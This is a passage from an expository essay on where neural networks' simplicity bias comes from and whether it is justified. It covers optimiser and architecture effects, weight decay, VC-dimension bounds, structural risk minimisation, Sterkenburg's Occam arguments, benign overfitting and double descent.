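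Teney and colleagues also built a network whose random weights favour no frequency over any other. Gradient descent can train it in the usual way, but the trained network was practically useless for prediction. Any bias in gradient descent was therefore not enough to make up for the architecture's lack of one.

A follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether ReLU is the best choice by learning the activation function from data. The function was a flexible curve with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve results on held-out data. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU settled on a slightly smoothed version of it, with little gain in accuracy. When the networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing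 among ten classes, the search found irregular curves. Networks with these curves computed more complex functions and were more accurate. On 16 tabular datasets, learned curves closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which usually do better on such data. Developers can therefore change the strength of the simplicity bias by replacing the activation function, and the best strength varies with the task.

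### The smallest fit

Gradient descent also has a bias of its own, which is easiest to see in linear regression. Take a model with two weights and a single training example, whose inputs are 1 and 2 and whose target is 5. The model fits perfectly whenever

w1 + 2w2 = 5

Both (1, 2) and (5, 0) satisfy w1 + 2w2 = 5, as do infinitely many other pairs. Let the loss be half the squared error, and write e for w1 + 2w2 − 5. The slope of the loss is e in the direction of w1 and 2e in the direction of w2, so every step changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2. Starting from (0, 0), the weights can only reach points of the form (t, 2t). Such a point fits the data when t + 4t = 5, which gives (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the weights pass through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and each step halves the remaining error.

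The solution (1, 2) is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Any other perfect fit equals (1, 2) plus some change (a, b) with a + 2b = 0. This change is at right angles to (1, 2), so by Pythagoras's theorem the fit's squared norm is 5 + a² + b². For (5, 0), the change is (4, −2) and the squared norm is 5 + 20 = 25.

The argument works for any number of weights and examples. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, whichever examples it uses, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of training inputs. Any other perfect fit equals the one training finds plus a vector at right angles to all of those inputs, so its norm is larger.

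The result depends on the starting point, the optimiser and the units of the inputs. Starting from (4, −2), gradient descent ends at (5, 0). An optimiser that always changed both weights by the same amount would go from (0, 0) to (5/3, 5/3). Measuring the second input in units ten times larger changes its value from 2 to 0.2. Gradient descent then finds a different rule, with weights of about 4.81 and 0.10 in the original units.

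No comparable theorem covers ordinary non-linear networks in general, but one does cover extremely wide networks under suitable training, because they behave like linear models with a fixed set of features. Another referee in the *Peer Review File* argued that this theory already explains fairly well why such networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues replied that the theory shows how to calculate a network's error from the match between its features and the task, but not why the two match. They added that these very wide networks do not learn new features during training, and they think learning features is important to how well ordinary networks perform.

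Outside that limit, small norms do not always predict what training finds. In Zhang and colleagues' division experiment, for example, the network had larger weights when it generalised than when it had only memorised.

Gradient descent may not be necessary for good generalisation. Chiang and colleagues found that networks with random weights usually generalise if they happen to fit the training data. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues re-examined this finding and report that it holds for a standard network, but not for their network without a frequency preference.

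### The order of learning

Gradient descent tends to learn some patterns before others, so a network may compute a simpler function early in training than it does later. The theory is clearest for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no ReLU or similar unit in between. In the smallest example, the product of two weights, ab, has to reach s, the strength of the pattern being learned. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so while both are tiny they grow exponentially at a rate set by s. The time the pattern takes to appear is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a pattern of strength 4 appears in about a quarter of the time of one of strength 1. In a larger network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first.

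Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, does not learn in this order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which splits each update of a weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same size. In the two-weight example, a and b then grow at a constant speed until each reaches √s. Both patterns start growing at the same time, and the pattern of strength 4 takes twice as long to finish as the pattern of strength 1. Training is faster because the model learns the patterns together instead of one after another.

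To see how this affects learning in a non-linear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit. A network could predict the label from either the shape or the pixel. They trained a convolutional network with SGD and with Muon, and tested it on images without the pixel and on images whose pixel was in the position for a different digit. The network relied on the shape alone for much longer with SGD than with Muon. By the end of the runs, the SGD network relied more on the shape, while the Muon network relied more on the pixel.

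SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel if the pixel was faint in training, and a lower one if it was bright. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to SGD learning the stronger of the two patterns first, which helps if that is the shape and hurts if it is the pixel. They report that SGD could also outperform Adam, long the default optimiser for deep networks, but they mainly analyse SGD and Muon.

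"Simple" has an unusual meaning here, because SGD followed the strength of each pattern in the data, which need not match the length of the pattern's description. A rule that checks the position of one pixel is much shorter to write down than a rule that recognises handwriting, yet SGD learned the handwriting first when the pixel was faint.

A second experiment made the effect of the optimiser easier to isolate. A linear network had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors. The input could use any of seven encodings and the output any of seven channels, with one hidden layer shared by all of them. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and channel. With SGD, the network gave the right answers for all 49, and the rank of its hidden layer was close to the minimum needed for the task. With spectral gradient descent, it fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly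 but did poorly on the others, and the rank of its hidden layer was much higher. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar failure in a small transformer trained with Muon.

### Weight decay

Developers can also add a bias deliberately through weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared norm of the weights, λ‖w‖², to the training objective, so that each step also shrinks the weights slightly. The connection between small weights and simple functions is loose in an ordinary ReLU network, but Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), constructs a network in which it is exact.

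Every weight in the first layer of this network is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit tests for a combination of answers, such as "the first is yes and the second is no", and the output unit outputs yes if any of these combinations holds. A further setting can reverse all the outputs. Each setting of the weights therefore corresponds to a logical formula. The formula's length, counted as the number of times answers appear in it, equals the number of non-zero weights in the first layer. The length of a rule's shortest formula of this kind is the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights with which the network can compute the rule.

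For example, the formula for "exactly one of the first two answers is yes" lists two combinations, yes–no and no–yes, with two answers each, so its length is four. Parity over k answers takes a formula of length k × 2^(k−1), which is 32 for four answers and 448 for seven.

Random weights already favour short formulas in this network. Mingard shows that weight decay then multiplies the probability of each rule that fits the data by about e^(−λ × length), assuming that the smallest weight setting for each rule dominates. In the experiments, the network was trained on up to 96 of the 128 possible inputs. Without weight decay, it eventually learned parities over as many as four answers, but its accuracy on parities over six or seven never rose above chance. Weight decay improved accuracy for parities over up to four answers but not for longer ones. With weight decay, the network found the exact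 shortest formula for parity over four answers. For parity over all seven answers, more training data lowered accuracy on unseen inputs.

Standard SGD cannot train this network, whose weights can only take a few fixed values. Mingard relied mainly on a random search that usually accepts changes if they reduce the error or the norm. A greedier search that resembles SGD gave qualitatively similar results. The thesis explains how weight decay can favour simple functions, but it does not show how much weight decay contributes in an ordinary network.

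### Which sources the evidence separates

Experiments without training show that architecture can produce a simplicity bias by itself. Architecture also affects what gradient descent finds, since the same training method generalises well in one network and is almost useless in another. The translation task is direct evidence that the optimiser matters too. SGD and spectral gradient descent trained the same network to fit the same data perfectly, but the functions they learned disagreed on new combinations. At least one of them was therefore not sampling perfect fits uniformly, which is what the theory of Valle Pérez and colleagues assumes SGD does.

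Mingard and colleagues' claim that architecture explains why networks generalise at all could still hold, because it concerns new cases from the same source as the training data, while the translation task tested combinations that training had left out entirely. The optimiser might matter little for the first kind of case but a great deal for the second.

The effect of random weights is hard to separate from the effect of the starting point. When Mingard and colleagues increased the spread of the weights, they made complex functions more common among random networks, but they also started gradient descent further from zero. In linear regression, starting further from zero can be enough to stop gradient descent from finding the fit with the smallest weights. Their successful predictions favour the random-weights explanation but don't rule out a contribution from the starting point. Teney,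 Hartmann and colleagues partly avoided the problem by changing a multiplier inside the network instead of the weights.

In many networks, the sources also favour the same functions. In Mingard's logical network, for example, short formulas tend to be common among random weights and also have small norms. If training produces a short formula there, researchers cannot tell which source was responsible. They would need tasks on which the sources favour different functions, and they have few of these for large networks.

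Unlike the networks in all of these experiments, a reward model usually starts training from the weights of a language model, so the functions that random weights tend to produce don't describe its starting point. Part of its bias may therefore come from what the language model learned before reward training, as the effect of pretraining seeds in *Helping or Herding?* suggests.

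## The argument from limited capacity, and regularisation

Explaining where a simplicity bias comes from does not justify it. The classical argument for preferring simplicity comes from statistical learning theory and concerns whole hypothesis classes. A learner that chooses from a small class has fewer chances to find a rule that fits the training data by luck, so its training error is a better guide to its expected error on new data.

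### Rules that fit by luck

Suppose the mango buyer settles on one rule in advance and then tries it on m mangoes. Its training error is the average of m independent trials, so it approaches the true risk as m grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance of a large difference:

P(|L_D(h) − L_S(h)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

With 10,000 mangoes, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the two figures differ by no more than 0.014.

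A learning algorithm picks a rule after seeing the data, because the rule fits, and if there are enough rules, some will fit by luck. Suppose there are 2^20 rules (about a million) whose labels all came from coin tosses, so that each has a true risk of about 1/2. Any one of them has only a one-in-a-million chance of labelling 20 mangoes correctly, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent. A learner that returned this rule would have a training error of zero, yet the rule would mislabel about half of all new mangoes.

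The theory therefore asks for uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true risk for every hypothesis in the class at once. In a finite class H, the chance that at least one hypothesis misleads is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, |H| × 2e^(−2mε²). If we set this sum equal to δ, the probability of a misleading sample that we are willing to accept, and solve for ε, we get

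ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, no hypothesis in H has a generalisation gap larger than ε. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound depends on the size of the class as follows:

| Hypotheses in the class | Largest gap, ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 2^20 | 0.03 |
| 2^2,000 | 0.26 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 5.9 |

Going from one hypothesis to a million only about doubles the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size. The last figure is uninformative, since two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. Yet a network with only 31,250 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^1,000,000 possible settings. Bringing its bound down to 0.03 would take about 385 million examples.

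### Choosing the rule that fits best

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means returning a hypothesis with the lowest training error in the class. Suppose that ε is 0.03 and that the best rule in the class has a true risk of 10 per cent. The training error of that rule is then at most 13 per cent. The rule that ERM returns fits at least as well, so its training error is also at most 13 per cent, and its true risk is at most 16 per cent. In general,

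L_D(rule returned by ERM) ≤ L_D(best rule in the class) + 2ε

With uniform convergence, then, the buyer's rule is probably almost as good as the best in the class, and its training error is a fair indication of how good it is. If the class is poor, the training error will probably be high, and the buyer can look for a better class. But if the best rule in the class misjudges 45 per cent of mangoes, the bound guarantees only an error rate of at most 51 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

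The formula for finite classes does not cover an infinite class, such as all straight lines across the mango square. But lines can label a given sample in only a limited number of ways. For 100 mangoes, no three of which lie on one line, lines produce 9,902 of the 2^100 possible labellings. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set that the class can label in every possible way. If it is a finite number d, the number of labellings the class can produce for m inputs grows no faster than roughly m^d.

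If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every m there is some set of 2m inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A sample of m examples from that set leaves at least half of it unseen, and the rules that fit the sample include one for every possible labelling of the unseen inputs, as the 2^64 surviving rules did in the seven-answer example.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's central result, now called the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, is that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The bound then has the form

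ε = c × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where c is a constant. Halving ε takes four times as much data. The bound holds for every possible source of examples, as long as the examples are independent draws from it.

### An argument for small classes

Tom Sterkenburg builds a justification on this theorem in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, whose final version dates from November 2024. He calls it a means-ends argument, because it recommends simplicity as the means to a guarantee and makes no claim that simple rules are more often true. It has two premises:

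1. To guarantee that training error indicates true risk, and that ERM finds nearly the best rule in the class, one must keep the hypothesis class simple, in the sense of low VC dimension.
2. One should aim for these guarantees.

The conclusion is that one should keep the hypothesis class simple. Premise 1 is one direction of the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. Premise 2 cannot hold without limit, because a class with a single hypothesis has the strongest guarantee but leaves nothing to learn.

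The limit comes from splitting the true risk of the learned rule into two parts:

true risk = risk of the best rule in the class + shortfall from that best rule

Enlarging the class can lower the first term but weakens the bound on the second. The theory bounds only the second term, the shortfall. Whether the class contains a good rule depends on what the buyer knows about mangoes. Domingos objected in 1999 that the theorems don't show which small class to choose. Sterkenburg accepts this and replies that learning always starts from some existing beliefs. On his argument, people should express those beliefs in as small a class as they honestly can.

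### Short hypotheses and the Anti-Occam theorem

People often cite this theory to support short hypotheses rather than small classes. The main source for that reading is the 1987 paper "Occam's Razor", by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. They worked in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, a version of learning theory that also limits computing time, and assumed labels without noise.

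Keinath-Esmail and Louis define an Occam algorithm as one that takes m examples of a target rule describable in at most ℓ bits and, in a reasonable time, returns a hypothesis that fits them all. The hypothesis must have a description of at most ℓ^c × m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. This limit is looser than requiring the shortest rule that fits because, for some kinds of rule, no known method can find the shortest one in a reasonable time.

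A hypothesis with a true risk above ε fits m noiseless examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. With r candidates, the probability that at least one such hypothesis fits them all is therefore at most r(1 − ε)^m. For a 20-bit target, with c = 1 and α = 1/2, an algorithm given 10,000 examples may return a hypothesis of up to 2,000 bits, whose true risk is at most 13 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With a million examples, the limit rises to 20,000 bits, but the bound on the risk falls to 1.4 per cent because the number of examples has grown faster than the permitted length.

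This calculation uses only the number of candidates, so Herrmann could prove a similar theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) for his Anti-Occam algorithm, which considers an equal number of the most complex hypotheses. Herrmann argues that if Blumer and colleagues' theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, his own would justify preferring complex ones.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that "the most complex hypotheses" may not exist, since there is no longest description. More importantly, they argue that a small class is useful only if it contains a rule that fits. An Occam algorithm's length limit never falls below ℓ, so its class always includes the target. An Anti-Occam algorithm's class might not include it. The algorithm could include every rule above a certain length, but then its class would no longer be small. Removing 2^20 rules from the 2^128 rules on seven answers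 leaves almost all of them, and for a true risk of 3 per cent the bound would then require about 3,000 examples to learn a list of 128 labels. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* points out that a random set of rules would be small enough to give a useful bound. However, such a set would rarely contain a rule that fits.

Herrmann also complained that the theorem runs in only one direction, from Occam algorithms to learnability. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite a 1990 partial converse by Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt. For many families of rules, an Occam algorithm can learn them if any efficient method can. Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not think this makes simplicity evidence of truth, since it does not show that an Occam algorithm is better than the alternatives.

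The two sides therefore agree on the main question. Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend description length as a convenient way to order hypotheses, because it starts at zero and there are few short descriptions. A learner that knows nothing about the target can raise the length limit until some rule fits. In principle, another ordering with a natural starting point would also work.

### Structural risk minimisation

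Raising the limit until a rule fits works only when the labels contain no noise. With noisy labels, a larger class nearly always fits the sample better, so the learner needs a rule for when to stop. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method, adds a penalty for the capacity of the class.

Before seeing any data, the user arranges the hypotheses in a sequence of classes H_1, H_2 and so on, each with a finite VC dimension. Usually each class contains the one before it, as the quadratics contain the straight lines. The user also gives each class a weight w(n), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights divide up δ, the accepted chance of a misleading sample, so that class n receives w(n) × δ. Adding up the shares shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the bounds for all the classes hold together. The penalty for class n is its bound:

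penalty(n) = c × √((VCdim(H_n) + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

SRM returns the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. If a hypothesis belongs to several classes, the smallest penalty counts.

Suppose that one class contains 2^20 rules and a larger one 2^2,000, and that each class has weight 1/2. With 10,000 examples, the finite-class formula gives penalties of about 3 and 26 points. If the best training errors are 12 per cent in the small class and 3 per cent in the large one, error plus penalty comes to 15 points for the small class and 29 for the large one, so SRM chooses from the small class. With a million examples, the penalties fall to 0.3 and 2.6 points. If the training errors stay the same, SRM now chooses from the large class, even though the true rule has not changed.

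Structural risk minimisation can handle collections of rules that are too large for empirical risk minimisation, such as the polynomials of every degree, which together have infinite VC dimension. However, its guarantee is weaker. The selected rule's true risk probably exceeds the best rule's by at most twice the penalty for the class that contains the best rule, and nobody knows beforehand which class that is.

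### From the theorem to weight decay

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is a form of regularisation, which means giving up some fit to the training data in exchange for simplicity. Weight decay does something similar by adding a penalty, λ‖w‖², to the training loss. Suppose we sort a network's possible weight settings into nested classes, each containing every setting up to a given norm. If training finds the minimum of the penalised loss, the resulting weights have the lowest training loss of any setting with an equal or smaller norm. Weight decay therefore selects both a class and the best-fitting rule in it, much as SRM does.

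This defence works only if a smaller norm means less capacity. For linear models that output a score, it does under a measure called Rademacher complexity, which records how well a class can match random plus and minus signs. If the weight norm is at most B and the inputs have norm at most R, then

Rademacher complexity ≤ B × R / √m

With R = 1 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.01 for B = 1 and 0.1 for B = 10, however many weights the model has. VC dimension doesn't show this difference, because halving all the weights and the threshold of a linear yes-or-no rule leaves every label unchanged, so capping the norm does not reduce the number of possible labellings. The defence therefore needs a loss that depends on the size of the scores.

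In Mingard's logical network, limiting the weights also limits the length of the formula. This connection is looser in ReLU networks, because rescaling the weights can change their norm without changing the function.

Early neural-network researchers sometimes followed the theory quite closely. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues justified their convolutional network for handwritten digits partly by its small number of free parameters and reduced VC dimension. Developers now usually choose architectures by trial and error and set λ by testing several values on held-out data. SRM's penalty would be hard to calculate, because only loose upper bounds on a network's VC dimension are available. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical bounds are vacuous for modern deep networks, many of which generalise well without any explicit penalty.

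Sterkenburg extends his argument to regularisation in a 2026 paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*. He makes no claim there about dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, or early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the data as closely as it could. The defence of weight decay is an analogy with structural risk minimisation (SRM), and its strength depends on how closely the norm of the weights tracks capacity in a given network.

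### Whether the guarantee is worth having

The 2026 argument has the same form as the one for small classes:

1. To have SRM's guarantees for a complex class, one must trade fit for simplicity.
2. One should aim for these guarantees.

The conclusion is that, with a complex class, one should trade fit for simplicity. Premise 1 is not quite a theorem here. Sterkenburg proves that ERM cannot provide the guarantee for any class of infinite VC dimension. His proof uses a source that gives the wrong label a third of the time. Because the class can fit any labelling of the relevant inputs, ERM copies the wrong labels along with the right ones. For every large enough m, there is a source of this kind for which ERM has more than a 1 in 45 chance of being at least 1/48 worse than a chosen reference rule. This rules out ERM but not every other method without a penalty, and Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation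 as a possible exception.

One difficulty with premise 2 is that the guarantee describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample, and doesn't give the probability that the particular rule it produced is good. Sterkenburg acknowledges that a further step is necessary. One can reason that either the rule's training error is close to its true risk or something very unlikely has happened. Alternatively, one can adopt a policy of trusting such rules, which will rarely go wrong in the long run. Someone who rejects both steps has little reason to want the guarantee.

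The guarantee also covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it no longer applies when a reward model scores answers from a newly optimised policy. Because it must hold for every possible distribution, it can require far more data than a typical problem needs.

A held-out test set offers much of the same assurance more easily. A trained network is a single fixed rule, so with 10,000 test cases its test error is within 0.014 of its true risk with 95 per cent confidence, however complex the network is. Choosing the best of 100 trained networks on those cases widens this margin only to 0.02. Sterkenburg notes that such validation may be preferable to SRM when data are plentiful. Test sets therefore weaken the claim that one must regularise to get an informative error estimate. The example of the 100 networks also confirms that capacity matters rather than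 the complexity of individual rules, since the networks are very complicated but form a tiny class.

### Betting on an order

SRM's guarantee depends on how the user has arranged the classes. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, used this to question whether simplicity leads to truth. They compared ERM, applied to a simple and a complex class combined, with SRM, which penalises the complex class more, and derived upper bounds on how many examples each method needs to select a rule from the correct class. SRM has the better bound if the true rule lies in the simple class, and ERM does if it lies in the complex one. They add that the answer also depends on the number of training examples.

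Sterkenburg replies that a higher upper bound does not prove slower learning, but he accepts that the guarantee is better when the order suits the problem. He defends the bet as a favourable one, adapting Peter Grünwald's notion of "luckiness". In the mango square, lines have a VC dimension of 3 and quadratic borders have a VC dimension of 6. If we give the two classes equal weight and set δ to 0.05, SRM's bound is 14 per cent smaller than ERM's when the best rule is a line, and 4 per cent larger when it is not.

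Structural risk minimisation (SRM) compares better with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) when there are more classes. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes with equal weights and VC dimensions from 1 to 100. SRM's bound is 44 per cent smaller than ERM's if the best rule first appears in class 25, and only 2 per cent larger if it first appears in class 100. ERM has the better bound only if the best rule first appears in one of the last five classes.

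Unequal weights allow a more specific bet. In the extreme case, each hypothesis is its own class and only its weight matters. Suppose a hypothesis with a k-bit description receives the weight 2^(−k), in a code where these weights add up to at most 1. With 10,000 examples, the penalty is then 0.03 for a 20-bit rule and 0.26 for a 2,000-bit rule.

The bound depends on a rule's weight rather than its length, so it does not prove that short rules generalise better. Someone who had given one particular 2,000-bit rule a weight of 2^(−20) would get the same 0.03 for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, whose textbook presents this method, conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The bound requires only that the user fix the weights before seeing the sample, so they cannot give a convoluted rule a high weight after noticing that it fits.

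The bet is favourable, but a user who loses it still has no useful bound. People turn to SRM because ERM's bound for the whole collection is too weak to use, and a bound 2 per cent weaker is no use either. Sterkenburg answers that the user can at least tell from SRM's output how the bet went. If the selected rule comes from an early class, its training error is informative, and the user can use it to decide whether to keep the rule. If the rule comes from a late class, the order probably did not suit the problem, and the user should start again.

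This is an advantage over ERM on the whole collection, which gives the same weak bound in every case. But if the user designs a new sequence of classes after seeing the data, the bound for that sequence is not guaranteed to hold, because the classes must be chosen independently of the sample. To get a valid bound, the user must either collect fresh data or have reserved some weight at the start for later attempts.

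### Whether the argument assumes a simple world

The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity in induction are merely stand-ins for facts about the subject. According to Sterkenburg's account of Norton's analysis, curve fitting relies on facts about how errors arise, which parametrisation suits the domain, and which order of curves matches the processes that produced the data. If Norton is right, SRM's preference for low capacity is a disguised assumption that the world is simple in the corresponding way, and any justification based on it is circular.

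Sterkenburg's first reply is that SRM can converge on the lowest possible true risk as the data grow without limit, even if the best rule is in none of the early classes. This requires only that the classes together can approximate every possible rule. Following Grünwald, he concludes that preferring simple classes when data are scarce is a strategy, which can be clever or foolish but not true or false. He concedes that convergence alone is weak support, because it may take arbitrarily long. When the possible inputs can be listed one by one, even an algorithm that memorises its examples and answers "no" to everything else converges. The main support must therefore come from the guarantees for a sample of a given size, together with the luckiness argument.

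Norton and Sterkenburg are partly answering different questions. As Norton holds, whether the selected rule predicts well depends on facts about the domain, which can't be derived from a theorem about capacity. But people have to decide whether to penalise capacity before they know those facts. Someone who has no idea whether the best rule lies early or late in the sequence can still accept a small loss in one case for a large gain in the other. This reasoning doesn't assume that the truth is simple, though it does assume a stable source of independent examples, which is a substantial fact about the world.

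The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer a small class unless a larger one fits the data sufficiently better. Even the best rule in the chosen class may be poor. The argument also gives no reason to prefer a simple rule to a complicated one when both belong to the same class and fit the data equally well.

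## The argument for networks that fit their data perfectly

The guarantees of classical learning theory apply to learners that keep the hypothesis class small or accept a worse fit in exchange for a simpler rule. Many successful neural networks come from enormous classes and fit every training example, yet they predict new cases well. Researchers call this benign interpolation, or benign overfitting. The usual explanation is that training picks a simple rule from the large class.

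### Networks that fit random labels

The experiment that made the puzzle famous used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label with a random one, which left no pattern connecting the images to their labels. A small version of the convolutional network Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.8 per cent on the test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100 per cent on the training images, but scored 86 per cent on the test images.

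The runs with true and random labels used the same hypothesis class, so a bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the class must be the same for both. The gap was about 90 points with random labels and 14 with true labels. A valid bound of this kind must therefore be about 90 points or more, even for the true labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that networks' ability to fit random labels also rules out the reply that gradient descent reaches only a small, low-capacity part of the class. If the reachable part had low capacity, training error would have been a good guide to true risk, and the network could not have fitted unpredictable labels.

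Explicit regularisation did not explain the difference either. Switching off weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89 to 86 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network trained with dropout and weight decay still fitted about 90 per cent of the random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. The one exception was AlexNet, an older convolutional network. It failed to fit the random CIFAR-10 labels when weight decay was on, so a penalty on the weights can limit what some networks memorise.

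They also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted every label, and test error rose steadily as the randomised share grew. At intermediate shares, then, the networks had learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

Classical generalisation bounds do not explain why a learner that fits noisy data perfectly can still predict well. Suppose that 10 per cent of labels are wrong, in training and in use. A rule that fits the training data perfectly has zero training error but a true risk of at least 10 per cent, so its generalisation gap is at least 10 points, however much data there is. Classical bounds on this gap shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so they cannot apply to a learner that always fits such data perfectly. The theorems remain true because such a learner doesn't meet their conditions.

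### Double descent

Statistics textbooks describe a U-shaped curve in which error on new cases first falls and then rises as a hypothesis class grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended this curve to larger classes in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. One of their models adds up N fixed random waves and learns only how much of each to include. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model has just enough weights to fit every example. Beyond that point it fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

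At the peak, the model can usually fit the data in only one way, even if that fit is contorted. With more features, it can fit the data in infinitely many ways, and the training procedure picks the fit with the smallest weights. Adding features to an existing set can't increase the smallest weight norm that fits the data perfectly. In an illustration with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 reduced the scaled weight norm from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother. Belkin and colleagues describe choosing the smoothest function that fits the data as a form of Occam's razor.

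Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues later studied the pattern in deep networks. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports their finding that the peak grows with the share of wrong labels. Nakkiran's group also identified a version of the pattern that occurs within a single training run. Researchers still study this version, as in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026).

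The main criticism concerns the horizontal axis of the double descent plots. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the experiments on methods other than deep networks. In the decision tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. Once it could use no more, they added more trees and averaged their predictions. Adding trees never raised the error, so the second descent began exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier.

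In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Once there are more features than examples, the smallest-norm fit is equivalent to condensing the features into as many combinations as there are examples, and then fitting one weight to each. Further features improve the combinations without adding fitted weights. Curth and colleagues therefore replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each of these methods predicts with a weighted sum of the n training labels, s₁y₁ + … + s_n y_n, so they define

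effective parameters = n × average of (s₁² + … + s_n²) over new inputs

Averaging the labels of the 10 nearest examples out of 10,000 gives 1,000 effective parameters, and averaging 100 gives 100. Plotting test error against the number of effective parameters turned the double-descent curves back into U shapes. This result supports the classical curve, but it also supports part of the newer explanation, because the very large models that predicted well were less complex than their parameter counts suggested. The analysis deliberately excluded deep networks.

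Double descent now matters less than it once seemed to. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers no longer expect it under ordinary regularisation and early stopping. It also generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces it back at least to work from 1989, so it was not new in 2018. Double descent is still good evidence that parameter counts predict overfitting poorly.

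### Three premises

Sterkenburg and colleagues find a common argument in the explanations that followed these results. It has three premises:

1. Among the rules that fit the training data perfectly, training has an implicit bias towards some of them.
2. The bias is towards simple rules.
3. Simple perfect fits predict new cases better than other perfect fits do.

If all three claims are true, they explain how a network flexible enough to memorise any training data can still predict well. The first is hard to deny, since a learner that picked at random among the rules that fit the data would do no better than chance on unseen inputs. For linear models, the minimum-norm result also identifies which rule training returns.

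Proponents disagree about what "simple" means in the second premise. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin argued in a 2021 review that a learner should select the smoothest function that fits the training data perfectly, and called this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin (2021) made the more qualified claim that, in the linear models and simplified networks they analysed, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" part that fits the noise in the training labels.

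In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson identifies simplicity with low Kolmogorov complexity and denies that benign interpolation is special to neural networks. His main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the degree:

loss = misfit + Σ γ^j × w_j², with γ > 1

Here w_j is the coefficient of x^j. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x, but 1,024 if it is on x^10. If the misfit term has enough weight, the polynomial must fit the data closely, but it uses high powers only where low ones fail. The result is a straight line when the points lie on one, and a curve through every point even when the data are pure noise. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalised one and with a quadratic, on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed both at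 every sample size.

The polynomial example shows that a very flexible class of models need not overfit. It gives less support to the third premise, because Wilson chose a penalty that suits curves that depend mainly on low powers. In a neural network nobody chose the preference, so its suitability needs separate evidence.

### How a perfect fit can be harmless

A small linear model is enough to show how the spiky part can absorb noise without spoiling predictions. Suppose that the model has one shared weight w, which contributes to every prediction, and one private weight v_i for each training example. The private weight contributes s × v_i to the prediction for example i and nothing to any other. A perfect fit to the targets y_i then requires

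w + s × v_i = y_i for every i

Each v_i must therefore equal (y_i − w)/s, and the squared norm of all the weights is

w² + Σ (y_i − w)² / s²

With n examples, this is smallest when

w = (sum of the targets) / (n + s²)

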